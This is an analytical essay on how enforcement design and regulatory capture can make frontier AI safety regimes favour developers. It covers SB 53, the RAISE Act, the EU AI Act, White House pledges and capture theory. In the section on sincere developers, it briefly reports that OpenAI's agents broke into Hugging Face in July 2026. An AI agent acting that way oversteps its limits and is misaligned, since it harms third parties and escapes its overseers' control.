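# How enforcement design can make AI governance favour developers

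## A shared safety goal and the choices that give it effect

AI governance covers the laws, agreements and company policies that shape how organisations build and release AI. Much of it now concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Governments, campaigners and the companies themselves mostly profess the same aim, that these models should not cause serious harm. In Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), a diplomatic statement of 10 November, governments reaffirmed a "shared interest and common responsibility" in building AI that is safe and secure. The arrangements meant to achieve this differ widely in whether they are binding law or pledges, and in whether a public authority has the power to act or a company judges its own work.

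A governance regime is a set of rules or pledges together with the bodies and procedures that give them effect. Its stated objective, here preventing serious harm from AI, usually appears in a preamble, press release or list of legislative findings and imposes no obligations by itself. The regime's practical effect depends on its enforcement design, meaning who sets the standard, who monitors, who audits, what sanctions exist and who can impose them. A regime favours developers when it falls short of its stated objective in a way that systematically benefits some or all of them. Regulatory capture, in which industry influence produces the shortfall, is only one possible cause.

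California's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), illustrates the distinction. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) gives the law's purpose as helping the state "both boost innovation and protect public safety". An analysis for the California Assembly described the method as "a very light-touch approach" that uses transparency to ensure safety. Legislators acknowledged in the statute, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". The law pursues public safety mostly through disclosure, and so relies on a prediction that companies will manage risk better if they have to publish how they manage it.

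### Six regimes

The comparison draws mostly on six regimes. Two are pledges to the White House, one is European law and three are American state laws.

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration on safety, security and public trust, and others joined later. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* limits the commitments that mention particular models to models more powerful than any then on the market. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Congress has passed no such rules, so at federal level the commitments have not lapsed under their own terms, but they have never been legally binding.

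The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, places binding duties on every company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market, wherever the company has its headquarters. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Companies have additional duties for models that the Act classes as carrying systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones.

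SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025. It has applied since 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenues above $500 million. California is still working out how to implement it.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is also binding but does not take effect until 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reported that the state had opened registration for the large frontier developers the Act covers, again those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

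Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, also applies to large frontier developers and takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) identified it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers.

The newest regime is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" of 29 September 2026, signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The White House announced no mechanism for enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The agreement is voluntary, and House Speaker Mike Johnson described it to reporters as "a statement of principles" that "sets forth expectations" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Five days later President Trump put Jay Clayton, the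 director of national intelligence, in charge of a federal AI task force. The tasks listed in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) are coordinating the federal effort and reaching out to companies, consumers and others, and do not include policing the agreement.

### Five design choices

A legislature, a regulator, a technical committee or the developer itself can write the standard for what a developer must or must not do. SB 53 leaves much of this work to the developer. It requires a large company to publish and follow its own safety framework, which describes how the company assesses and limits severe risks, including the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could be catastrophic.

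Monitoring means continually collecting information about whether developers meet the standard. A regime can rely on what companies report about themselves, or it can equip officials to test models and inspect records independently.

An audit is a check by an outsider on whether a company's claims are true. Its value depends on what the auditor is allowed to see and on who selects and pays the auditor.

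Sanctions are the consequences of a breach, such as fines, damages or an order to withdraw a model. The weakest is bad publicity, which is the only sanction for breaking most pledges.

The enforcer is whoever may impose the sanction. Under SB 53, the state's Attorney General enforces the civil penalty. Other laws let injured people sue, and a pledge may have no enforcer.

The five choices depend on one another, so a regime is hard to judge from any one of them. A demanding standard achieves little if nobody outside the company can detect a breach. Even a modest standard can have some effect if an official has the power to enforce it. SB 53, for example, requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, which turns a company's own promises into legal duties. This also gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise less.

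### Why a sincere developer may take too little care

This matters because developers may not have enough reason to take the right precautions on their own, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a developer can test a model for two more months before release, at a cost of 20. The testing would prevent an expected harm of 100 (the size of the harm multiplied by its probability). The developer would bear 10 of that harm through lost customers, repairs and lawsuits, and other people would bear the other 90.

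Testing costs 20 and prevents a harm of 100, a net gain of 80 for society as a whole. The developer pays the 20 but would bear only 10 of the harm, so it loses 10 by testing and will skip it if it considers only its own costs and benefits. Any other precaution that would prevent this harm at a cost between 10 and 100 is likewise worthwhile for society but not for the developer. Economists call the part of the harm that falls on others an externality, and for frontier AI there is reason to think it could be large. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. Most of those victims would be neither shareholders nor staff of the developer, and a company cannot pay out more than it owns.

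Real developers consider more than their own finances, and many of the people who run them plainly worry about the harm. We can include this concern in the example by having the developer count each unit of harm to outsiders as some fraction of a unit of its own money. The precaution is then worthwhile to the developer if 10 plus that fraction of 90 exceeds 20, which requires a fraction above one ninth. A fairly mild concern for strangers is therefore enough, provided the developer has no competitors.

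A rival facing the same choice changes the developer's calculation. In this example, if only one company skips the testing, it ships first and takes 30 in profit from the other. The table shows the developer's own gain or loss relative to both companies skipping. It leaves out any concern for outsiders and any damage the rival's model does to the developer.

| | Rival takes the precaution | Rival skips it |
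|---|---|---|
| Developer takes it | −10 | −40 |
| Developer skips it | +30 | 0 |

A developer is 40 better off if it skips testing, whatever its rival does, and the same is true of the rival. A developer will now test only if it gives harm to outsiders more than four ninths of the weight it gives its own money, where one ninth was enough before. A company that gives it a weight between those two fractions will test if nobody can profit by skipping, but not otherwise. It can sincerely ask for a common rule while declining to test alone. The extra 30 a developer gains by skipping is mostly a transfer from one company to another, so the case for testing is about as strong for society as it was before.

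The evidence is mixed on how closely the industry resembles the example. Duball relays a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI executives pressed for faster model testing, which then went ahead without appropriate security checks. Staff concerns had gone unheeded months before the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This is what we would expect from the example if a company is in a hurry, though the emails do not show how executives weighed harm to outsiders. But Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the White House meeting. OpenAI presumably gave something up by doing so, and no law is reported to have forced it. California's legislators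 also found a mixed record when they wrote SB 53. The major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail to protect the public.

### The argument in premises

The case that enforcement design can make a safety regime favour developers has this structure:

1. Governments, developers and the public share the goal of preventing serious harm from AI.
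2. The payoff to a developer from taking a precaution is smaller than the payoff to society, and competition widens the difference.
3. The enforcement design leaves the decisive choices to the developer, or gives them to an enforcer too weak to change the developer's payoffs.
4. Therefore the safety that the regime achieves falls short of the goal that it declares.

The safety goal in the first premise seems widely shared, but it comes with other goals. The Paris Declaration pairs safety with making AI useful and "widely available to all". Newsom's office paired safety with innovation, and Trump, on the day he signed the September agreement, promised never to "stifle the growth" of the technology. A government that accepts some risk in exchange for faster medical research may therefore be pursuing another of its goals rather than failing at safety. Before anyone can measure a shortfall in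 safety, they have to establish how much was promised.

Industry leaders dispute the second premise. "There's no conflict between innovation, technology and safety," said Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, after the September meeting. Trump gave reporters a reason for this view, saying that if something goes wrong, "their companies are at stake". In the example, this would mean that the developer's share of the harm is much larger than 10. Above 20, a developer without a rival would take the precaution out of self-interest. Lawsuits also raise the share. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, and Duball notes that Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society at Harvard, disagrees with the industry leaders. He told reporters that race dynamics are driving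 unsafe decisions by frontier developers "whose costs are borne by the American people".

People disagree about the third premise partly over facts and partly over what counts as weakness. Leaving decisions to developers may be the best use of scarce knowledge. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a multi-author Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, defends trusting companies to design their own risk management, because they hold much of the expertise, while public bodies verify their claims. The report also warns that governments that legislate too early may lock in ineffective rules. It is still unclear whether verification will be strong enough, since the report urges California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

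In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) argue that Congress should create an expert agency to enforce rules on safety testing and transparency. They also describe how, in June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls, which were designed for other purposes, to force Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models. The restriction ended within weeks after informal negotiations. The episode shows that a government can act forcefully without a strong regulatory regime, but developers cannot easily plan their precautions around powers used so unpredictably.

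A reader may accept all three premises and still reject some of what critics infer from the conclusion. A regime can fall short of its goal and still do better than any workable alternative, if officials would have chosen worse precautions than the companies did. The premises also don't imply bad faith, because the payoffs can lead to the shortfall even when the developer is sincere and the legislature is independent. The further claim that companies obtained a weak design by influencing the people who wrote it is about causes and needs separate evidence.

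## What regulatory capture is and how to recognise it

"Regulatory capture" means that a safety regime is weak because of the companies it covers. A regime may also be weak because of a poorly funded agency, an honest political compromise or an accident, and these causes need different remedies. More money helps an agency that can't afford engineers, but it doesn't stop a legislature from taking its amendments from lobbyists. Scholars have argued for half a century over what someone has to prove before using the term.

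### From Stigler to a three-part test

The modern theory of regulatory capture began with *The theory of economic regulation* (Stigler, 1971). Stigler argued that industries generally acquire their own regulation, and that the state designs and runs it mainly for their benefit. He described four things government can offer an industry: money, barriers against new competitors, restraints on rival products and fixed prices. In return, the industry provides votes and campaign resources.

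The public tends to lose this contest because each person has so little at stake. Stigler's example was the quota system for imported oil, which cost Americans at least $5 billion a year. Refiners had far more at stake than the average American, who lost about $25 a year in a population of roughly 200 million, too little to make studying oil policy worthwhile, let alone changing a vote over it.

Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to them. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, where roads were good, and where trucks threatened the railways less because the average rail journey was long. These three variables explained about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The pattern fits the theory and shows whose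 interests the limits matched, but it doesn't show what anyone did to obtain them. Stigler called the railways' participation in Texas and Louisiana incontrovertible, but the evidence he offered was the rule itself, which let trucks that served two or more railway stations carry only half as much as trucks that served one.

Carrigan and Coglianese's *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* notes that the phrase "regulatory capture" appears nowhere in Stigler's article. Dal Bó's review of the literature that followed, *Regulatory Capture* (2006), gave later writers two definitions. The broad one, which *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes, covers any process "through which special interests affect state intervention in any of its forms". The narrow one, as *Regulation and Regulatory Capture* paraphrases it, covers only regulated firms that manipulate the authorities meant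 to supervise them. Neither works well for AI. Under the broad definition, a developer that persuades a legislator to correct a real mistake has captured the law, because the definition doesn't require harm to the public. The narrow one leaves out legislatures, where most binding AI rules begin.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, proposed a stricter definition. Capture occurs when something has "consistently or repeatedly" turned regulation away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry, and when the industry's own "intent and action" brought this about. It can happen in a statute or in the way an agency applies one. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore supply:

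1. a baseline, meaning an account of what the public interest requires that is specific enough for someone to show it to be wrong;
2. a shift in policy away from that baseline and towards the industry;
3. deliberate action by the industry in pursuit of the shift, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Neither a motive nor a suggestive document is enough to prove regulatory capture. In an 1892 letter, the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator. Olney expected the commission to become more inclined to take "the business and railroad view of things" as it aged. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter, which scholars have often quoted as proof of early capture, shows only that one interested observer predicted capture.

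Moss and Carpenter (2014) also treat capture as a matter of degree in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the book's concluding chapter. If a regulation has benefits B and costs K, and capture causes a loss C, the public keeps B − K − C. Suppose, with invented figures, that a safety law has benefits of 100 and costs of 40, so it would be worth 60 without capture. If lobbying causes a loss of 25, the law is still worth 35, and capture is weak. If lobbying causes a loss of 70, the law is worth −10, so the public would be better off without it, and capture is strong. Moss and Carpenter suspect that weak capture is common and strong capture rare, but they concede that evidence on capture is still thin.

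Stigler mainly had in mind industries that want more regulation to keep out competitors. Carpenter and Moss think the opposite has been more common in recent decades. In what they call corrosive capture, companies get rules weakened or get agencies to stop enforcing them. One of their examples is preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking regulators ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they supervised. Richard Posner, a judge and legal scholar who contributed to the same book, objects to calling this "capture", because a firm that wants a weaker regulator isn't trying to take control of one. The disagreement is mostly about wording. For AI safety, corrosive capture matters at least as much as the kind Stigler described, and it needs a different remedy, because repealing a law that companies have weakened would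 free them from it entirely.

### Four cases that resemble capture

A regulator that relies on industry for expertise may still be doing its job. Nolan McCarty, another contributor to the book, modelled regulators who pursue the public interest in a field so complex that they need specialised information from the companies. Their decisions can favour industry and still be better for the public than either a ban or no regulation. A former congressional staffer gave an example of how hard this is to judge from the inside. For one hearing, a cryptocurrency exchange sent several former senior officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime, and they offered "a mix of genuinely helpful information" and points that suited the company. The exchange acted deliberately, which meets part of the test, but nothing in the example shows that policy changed or that the public was worse off. To call it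 capture, we would need to know whether Congress adopted the self-serving points and whether an independent expert would have advised against them.

The next case concerns incapacity. Facebook let advertisers target housing advertisements by race, and a grantmaker who funds technology work recalled that officials let some companies break long-standing rules for as much as ten years. The explanation given was that the enforcers "didn't understand what was happening" and lacked the capacity to apply old rules to new technology. Enforcement clearly shifted away from the baseline, but on this account the cause was ignorance rather than lobbying. This would look more like capture if companies had misled the enforcers or worked to keep their budgets small, so when an agency is underfunded, it is worth finding out who opposed its funding.

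Sometimes elected politicians openly choose to favour an industry. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, critics accused the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling, of being a rubber stamp for BP. Christopher Carrigan's study of the agency, which Moss and Carpenter summarise, found that industry did put pressure on it. But voters and legislators also wanted drilling, and legislators had given the agency aims that were hard to reconcile, so capture can explain at most part of its record. Carpenter and Moss think deregulation is less likely to count as capture when elected politicians do it than when an agency does it alone, because voters can punish the politicians. California openly paired innovation with safety in SB 53, which looks like a choice of this kind. Anyone who calls the law captured would have to show that companies changed what legislators chose,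 and that the public was worse off as a result.

A policy can also favour established companies even when they haven't campaigned for it. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the band of frequencies open to broadcasters, which limited the room for new stations. Later writers treated this as a classic case of capture, but David Moss and Jonathan Decker re-examined the record and found essentially no evidence that broadcasters had exerted improper influence. Broadcasters had little need to, because every major interest group, including listeners, supported a decision that kept costs down and protected the quality of existing broadcasts. Even if they had lobbied hard, it would be difficult to show that the decision shifted away from the public interest. Health and safety rules often have a similar side effect. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022)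 summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's point that large drug companies can afford to prove a medicine safe far more easily than small ones can, even where the requirement is good for patients.

### Fifteen ways to influence AI policy

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) applies this literature to general-purpose AI. It defines capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers through an identifiable mechanism. A policy failure without company involvement is not capture, and neither is lobbying that does the public no harm. This definition is easier to satisfy than Carpenter and Moss's test because it doesn't require separate proof of intent. It also covers more than the text of a law, so selective enforcement or an unfunded agency can count as capture.

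Wei and colleagues then list fifteen mechanisms in five groups. The table shows in how many of the 17 interviews experts identified each mechanism as important or described its use in AI policy. It omits the number where the paper doesn't state one.

| Group | Mechanism | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Personal engagement | Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| | Procedural obstruction, such as stalling a committee | 1 |
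| Incentive shaping | Donations, gifts and bribes | 4 |
| | Private threats | 0 |
| | Revolving door between government and industry jobs | not stated |
| Information capture | Agenda-setting | 15 |
| | Information management, such as withholding data | 9 |
| | Information overload | 1 |
| Cultural capture | Group identity | not stated |
| | Relationship networks | not stated |
| | Status | 7 |
| Indirect capture | Academic capture | 10 |
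| | Capture of private regulators, such as auditors and standards bodies | not stated |
| | Public relations | not stated |
| | Media capture | not stated |

In information capture, companies influence policy by shaping what policymakers know. Companies that set the agenda decide which problems officials think about and which solutions look normal. Several experts counted companies' own safety policies and the 2023 White House commitments as agenda-setting because they gave legislators a ready-made template. Wei and colleagues add that such templates can be beneficial. Companies can also practise information management, which means controlling facts that only they have. One example from the interviews was OpenAI's decision to disclose less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models.

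Cultural capture works through the people policymakers admire and mix with. An interview in ProMarket traces the idea to financial regulators before the crisis of 2007–2009, many of whom probably believed sincerely that deregulation was right. They may have heard good arguments or been dazzled by rich and clever people from Wall Street. The experts on AI described something similar in elected officials who want to be close to "the cool tech CEO". A sincere regulator can still be captured under Carpenter and Moss's definition, which requires intent only from the industry. But it is very hard to document that companies set out to create the climate of opinion and that the public suffered for it, as the definition requires.

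The revolving door is easier to see. Cédric O, a former French secretary of state for digital affairs, became involved with the French AI company Mistral and lobbied for a provision in the EU AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements. This is good evidence of deliberate action, but capture also requires that his lobbying changed the law and that the change left the public worse protected. A job history can't establish either. In the United States, a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, left for a policy job at Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI. Experts disagreed about how much the revolving door mattered at the time, though several expected it to matter more once there were rules to interpret.

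The interviews took place in January and February 2024 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Interviews suit this subject because much of the activity is private. They are good evidence that these practices exist and of what they look like, but much weaker evidence of how often the practices occur or whether they work. Wei and colleagues chose their experts for their knowledge and availability rather than at random, and showed them a list of mechanisms before asking which were most relevant. The experts mentioned agenda-setting fifteen times and donations four times, which reflects what worried them but doesn't mean that agenda-setting has nearly four times the effect. The sample also left out anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. That protected the study from self-serving denials, but it also excluded the people who know most about what the companies intended.

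Most of the experts did not think that industry had captured American AI policy, although many were uneasy about its level of influence. At the time, there were few binding rules to capture. Companies nonetheless dominated the conversation. Wei and colleagues cite a count showing that industry organisations had hired 85 per cent of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, found that participants in the Senate's 2023–24 hearings on AI oversight came overwhelmingly from the technology industry. These findings are evidence that industry had access to policymakers, but they don't show how far that access changed policy.

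### Counting capture in the news

In a larger study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, market influence, evasion of the law, and influence over knowledge and public debate. They found 249 instances in 100 news articles. Mechanisms that shape public debate appeared most often, followed by companies ignoring existing laws or interpreting them in contentious ways.

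Birhane and colleagues drew the first 25 articles at random from 100 that researchers had shared in a private discussion forum. The researchers had deliberately built this pool from stories about both regulation and capture, so it is unsurprising that all 25 contained at least one mechanism. The other 75 came from a more systematic search of Google News, which covered three periods around international AI summits between October 2023 and March 2025. From the 24,629 results, Birhane and colleagues removed duplicates, kept only Reuters articles, and filtered the headlines for words such as "openai", "musk", "antitrust" and "rule", which left 683. They picked 181 of these by headline and sampled 75.

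The choice of articles strongly affected the results. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the forum articles but only 3 per cent of the Reuters ones, and the revolving door appeared in 24 and 5 per cent respectively. The Reuters sample is the better guide to ordinary coverage, but its filter probably favoured stories about companies in legal trouble, which may be one reason evasion of the law ranks so high. Sixty-four of the 75 Reuters articles (85 per cent) contained a mechanism, but that figure doesn't measure how much of AI policy industry had captured, or even how much news about AI policy involves capture.

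The coding was also difficult. Two people read each article independently, and at first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100. For 35, their choices didn't overlap at all. They settled differences through discussion and dropped instances they couldn't agree on. This made the final labels more careful, but another team might well arrive at a different total.

A harder problem is that some of the 249 instances may not be regulatory capture. The list includes hyping a technology, breaking an existing law and "government adopting industry framing". A company that breaks a privacy law hasn't necessarily changed the law or its enforcement. And in a news story, an official who concluded independently that regulation harms competitiveness may look just like one whom a lobbyist persuaded. Birhane and colleagues state that they do not measure the extent of capture and that their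 results can't show effects on regulatory outcomes. Yet they also conclude that their findings show its "breadth and depth" and that policymakers should treat the industry's influence as an emergency. Their method supports the more modest conclusion that journalists have reported a wide range of tactics that could lead to capture, so the list is most useful as a guide to where to look for it.

### Objections to the idea of capture

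Critics of the concept of regulatory capture object that nobody can say what the public interest is. The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 different goals for AI regulation, including innovation, competitiveness and community empowerment, though there was some agreement, since preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. People with different goals may disagree about whether a law is captured or sensibly balanced. Carpenter and Moss accept that the public interest is contested, and ask only that anyone alleging capture state a version of it and defend it. If a regime declares an aim, a practical substitute is to measure the regime against that aim. This avoids a dispute about values, but it can miss earlier capture, in which companies persuaded a government to set a weak aim.

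Another objection is that people infer capture from results they dislike. Stigler encouraged this by arguing that we should deduce a regulation's real purpose from its effects. The economist Roger Noll saw that this risked circular reasoning, because every regulation moves money from some people to others, so anyone who looks for a winner will find one. The requirement to show deliberate and effective industry action is meant to prevent this circularity.

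Companies rarely publish their intentions, and Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. A test that demands proof of intent will therefore miss some real capture. Carpenter and Moss admit this, though they think false accusations are currently the more common error. How much proof is reasonable surely depends on what someone wants to do with it. A legislature doesn't need to prove past capture before it takes the modest precaution of making officials disclose their meetings with lobbyists. Abolishing an agency because industry has captured it requires much stronger evidence.

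Accusations of capture can also be used to oppose regulation. Some commentators use the term "reverse regulatory capture" for cases where a company that wants no rules warns that its rivals, or the largest firms, have captured the people writing them. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some accusations in the AI debate, particularly when they serve the accuser's commercial interests, and cite research on how talk of capture helped to legitimise the deregulation of Boston's ride-for-hire industry. Carpenter and Moss describe a similar use of capture claims in scholarship. A 2002 study by the economist Simeon Djankov and others concluded that strict rules on starting a business mainly benefited politicians and bureaucrats. Djankov and colleagues at the World Bank later ran a programme that promoted removing such rules around the world.

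Someone who alleges capture out of self-interest can still be right, so the best response is to apply the same test to everyone. Companies may lobby for a rule to burden their competitors or against it to avoid the cost of safety. Even proving capture doesn't settle what to do, because a weakly captured law is by definition better than none, and the sensible remedy is usually to repair it. In the AI debate, most people who speak of capture mean that large companies want strict rules to shut out small ones. But only three of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed discussed the use of regulation to affect competition, while a majority feared that industry influence would weaken the rules too much or prevent them altogether.

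## Rules that only the largest developers can meet

Rules that are expensive to follow can benefit the largest developers at the expense of smaller rivals that can't afford to comply. A legislature corrects this by making compliance cheaper, exempting small companies or paying part of their costs. Weak rules, which benefit every developer at the public's expense, need the opposite remedy of being tightened or enforced.

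The two problems are easy to confuse because people call both "regulatory capture". In one essay, R Street, a free-market think tank, says AI companies are motivated by both fear of harsher rules and the wish to burden competitors. Knowing that a company lobbied is therefore of little use unless we also know what it asked for.

### How a large company can profit from a costly rule

Economists call the strategy "raising rivals' costs". The argument has five steps:

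1. A safety rule imposes a cost that doesn't grow in proportion to a company's size, such as an annual audit.
2. The cost therefore takes a larger share of a small company's revenue.
3. Small companies raise their prices, leave the market or never enter it.
4. The large company wins their customers or charges more, and gains more than it spends on complying.
5. It therefore has a financial reason to support the rule, whether or not the rule makes anyone safer.

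Suppose complying costs $20 million a year. That is 0.1 per cent of annual revenue for a developer that brings in $20 billion, but 50 per cent for one that brings in $40 million, which would put almost any company out of business.

The fourth step is harder to satisfy than it looks. If the small developer closes and all its customers move to the large one, the large one gains $40 million in revenue. At a 25 per cent profit margin, that adds $10 million in profit, half of what it spends on complying. It would break even only if two such rivals closed. Higher prices are a more plausible source of profit, because a rise of just over 0.1 per cent on sales of $20 billion would cover the cost, provided customers stayed. The large developer may also care more about what the rival could become than about its present sales. And if the large developer already does the required testing, complying costs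 it almost nothing.

But comparing the cost with revenue can exaggerate the burden on a young company. If investors have given the small developer $1 billion to train a frontier model, $20 million is 2 per cent of its budget. The rule would do far more damage to a small company that only adapts other people's models, which is a good reason not to apply frontier laws to such companies.

The argument also leaves out the benefits of the rule. In the earlier example, testing that cost 20 prevented an expected harm of 100, and the harm would be just as large if a small company released the model. If a company can't afford to test a model that dangerous, society may be better off without the release, even counting what customers lose. A rule that excludes small developers therefore isn't necessarily a mistake.

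### What a size threshold changes

Legislators can avoid much of the problem by exempting companies below a certain size. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act impose their main duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The table applies such a threshold to the invented cost of $20 million.

| Annual revenue | Cost without a threshold | Cost with a $500 million threshold |
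|---|---|---|
| $40 million | 50% | 0 |
| $499 million | 4% | 0 |
| $501 million | 4% | 4% |
| $20 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, cites these two laws as examples of how to protect smaller companies. Lawfare reports his view but adds that startups dispute whether the exemptions spare them in practice. For example, an exempt company might still have to produce safety documents if a large customer requires the same ones from every supplier.

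A threshold also creates a sudden cost for companies that grow past it. A developer that keeps 10 per cent of its revenue as profit earns about $50 million just below the line and about $30 million just above it. Its revenue would have to reach $700 million before its profit recovered. This burden falls most heavily on mid-sized challengers, whom the incumbents may fear most. Legislators could reduce it by phasing duties in, or by funding public testing through a levy proportional to revenue. A levy of 0.1 per cent would cost the largest developer in the example $20 million and the smallest $40,000.

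The more serious weakness is that revenue measures what a company can pay but is a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. A developer with rich investors and few customers could train a very capable model. Smaller companies can also catch up quickly through distillation, training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, trailed closed ones in cyber capabilities by six to ten months in 2025 and by four to seven months by mid-2026. An exemption based on revenue could therefore cover a company whose models are only months behind the frontier.

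Computing power is a more direct measure than revenue of what a model might be able to do. But distillation weakens that link too, and developers keep learning to get more from the same amount of computing. SB 53 uses both measures, so a low-revenue company that trains a very large model still has some obligations. In the example, exempting a small developer makes sense if testing its models would prevent less than 20 of expected harm. A legislature can't know precisely how much harm testing would prevent, and the right threshold will change as capabilities spread.

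If model size determines who needs approval, a startup whose models fall below the threshold doesn't need it. Erick Erickson, a conservative columnist, overlooks this in *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026) when he argues that if Congress creates an approval process "keyed to model size", Anthropic will clear the threshold and startups will not. His objection does apply to a startup that wants to build a model above the threshold. The objection would matter under the MONITOR Act, a Senate bill that would require approval before the release of any advanced model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe the bill as a full licensing regime and count it among three serious federal bills that would let government block dangerous models.

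Erickson prefers legal liability, because audits are a fixed cost while liability grows with what a product does. This argument is fair for ordinary harms but weaker for a catastrophe, since a small company's assets would cover only a tiny part of the damage.

### Baptists and bootleggers

The economist Bruce Yandle explained how a rule that serves private interests can win sincere support. Baptists supported bans on Sunday liquor sales for moral reasons, while bootleggers profited because their legal competitors had to close. The Baptists made the law respectable and the bootleggers had money at stake in keeping it, but the two groups didn't need to deceive each other or even meet.

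R Street applies this to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists and large developers as the bootleggers. It accepts that many advocates are sincere and that companies may share their concerns. It argues that fear of AI creates demand for strict rules, that incumbents facing strong competition want protection, and that their expertise and political organisation let them shape the rules to provide it. R Street concludes that private governance may be better than public regulation.

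There is real demand for AI rules. R Street counts more than 1,500 AI bills in state legislatures in a year, though many of them have nothing to do with frontier models. There is also decent evidence that incumbents have reason to fear competition. R Street cites research in which the technical lead passed between five or six companies, with another ten close behind, and estimates that quality-adjusted prices have fallen about 80 per cent since 2023. A company in that position would gain from less competition but also from weaker safety rules, so we can't infer from the pressure R Street describes which way the company will lobby.

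A company's support for a strict rule does not reveal its motive, because a developer that sincerely wants a common rule and one that wants to exclude startups may ask for the same thing. The details of the request are better evidence. A company that wants only safety should accept exemptions for low-risk developers and public funding for tests, while one that wants to exclude rivals should resist them. Anthropic does fairly well by this measure, since Amodei defends the revenue thresholds that exempt smaller companies, though Anthropic may give up little by supporting them if those companies don't threaten its business.

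Erickson also points out that investors in Anthropic fund groups that campaign for AI regulation. We would expect this from a coalition of Baptists and bootleggers, but equally from people whose worry about AI guides both their donations and their investments.

R Street's preference for private governance is the least convincing part of its case. R Street expects companies to compete at certifying safety, and customers to abandon any certifier that proves unreliable. But customers have much less reason to pay for protecting strangers than to demand a product that works for them. Private rules can also exclude rivals, as several American antitrust cases have shown.

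Open-weight developers have a separate complaint, which a size threshold can't resolve. Amodei wants regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block or reverse the release of models that fail safety tests. A developer can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but not one that thousands of people have downloaded. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares such proposals to letting makers of patented drugs design an approval process so onerous that generic drugs never reach the market. The analogy shows how a rival could gain, but a generic drug has the same active ingredient as a medicine already judged safe. An open-weight model may carry risks that its closed equivalent doesn't, because users can cheaply remove the refusals its developer trained into it, as Just Security points out. Erickson thinks Meta would be the most exposed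 competitor. Meta is a large company, so a strict rule would favour closed models over open-weight ones, whatever the size of the developer.

### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

Developers could also reduce competition by agreeing to delay new models. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that the major companies slow down together and admit outside evaluators to their offices, and within a day Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same arrangement. Such an agreement might relieve the pressure on a sincere developer to skip testing when its rivals do. It would also resemble a cartel, because companies that restrict supply together can usually charge more.

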